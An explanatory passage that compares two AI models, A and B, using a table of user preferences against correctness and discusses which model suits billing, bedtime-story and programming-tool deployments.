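|---|---|---|
| Both | 156 | 94 |
| Only A | 8 | 6 |
| Only B | 22 | 12 |
| Neither | 14 | 8 |

When both answers were right, users chose A 60% of the time, so they like something about it besides accuracy. When only B was right, they still chose A on 12 of 22 prompts, apparently because they missed A's errors or didn't mind them. Twenty-two prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but the company could collect more like these.

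A company that answers billing questions should choose B. Over a million answers, A would give 70,000 more wrong ones than B, and customers would often not notice until they had paid the wrong amount. An app for inventing bedtime stories might choose A, since a factual slip in a story does little harm and families may come back for the warmer style. For a programming tool that runs tests on every answer, many of A's mistakes would only require another attempt, so the choice might depend on waiting time.

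The billing company could also give B a friendlier tone, and the story app could ask A for shorter answers. Either change could affect accuracy, so they should rerun the same prompts before releasing the change.
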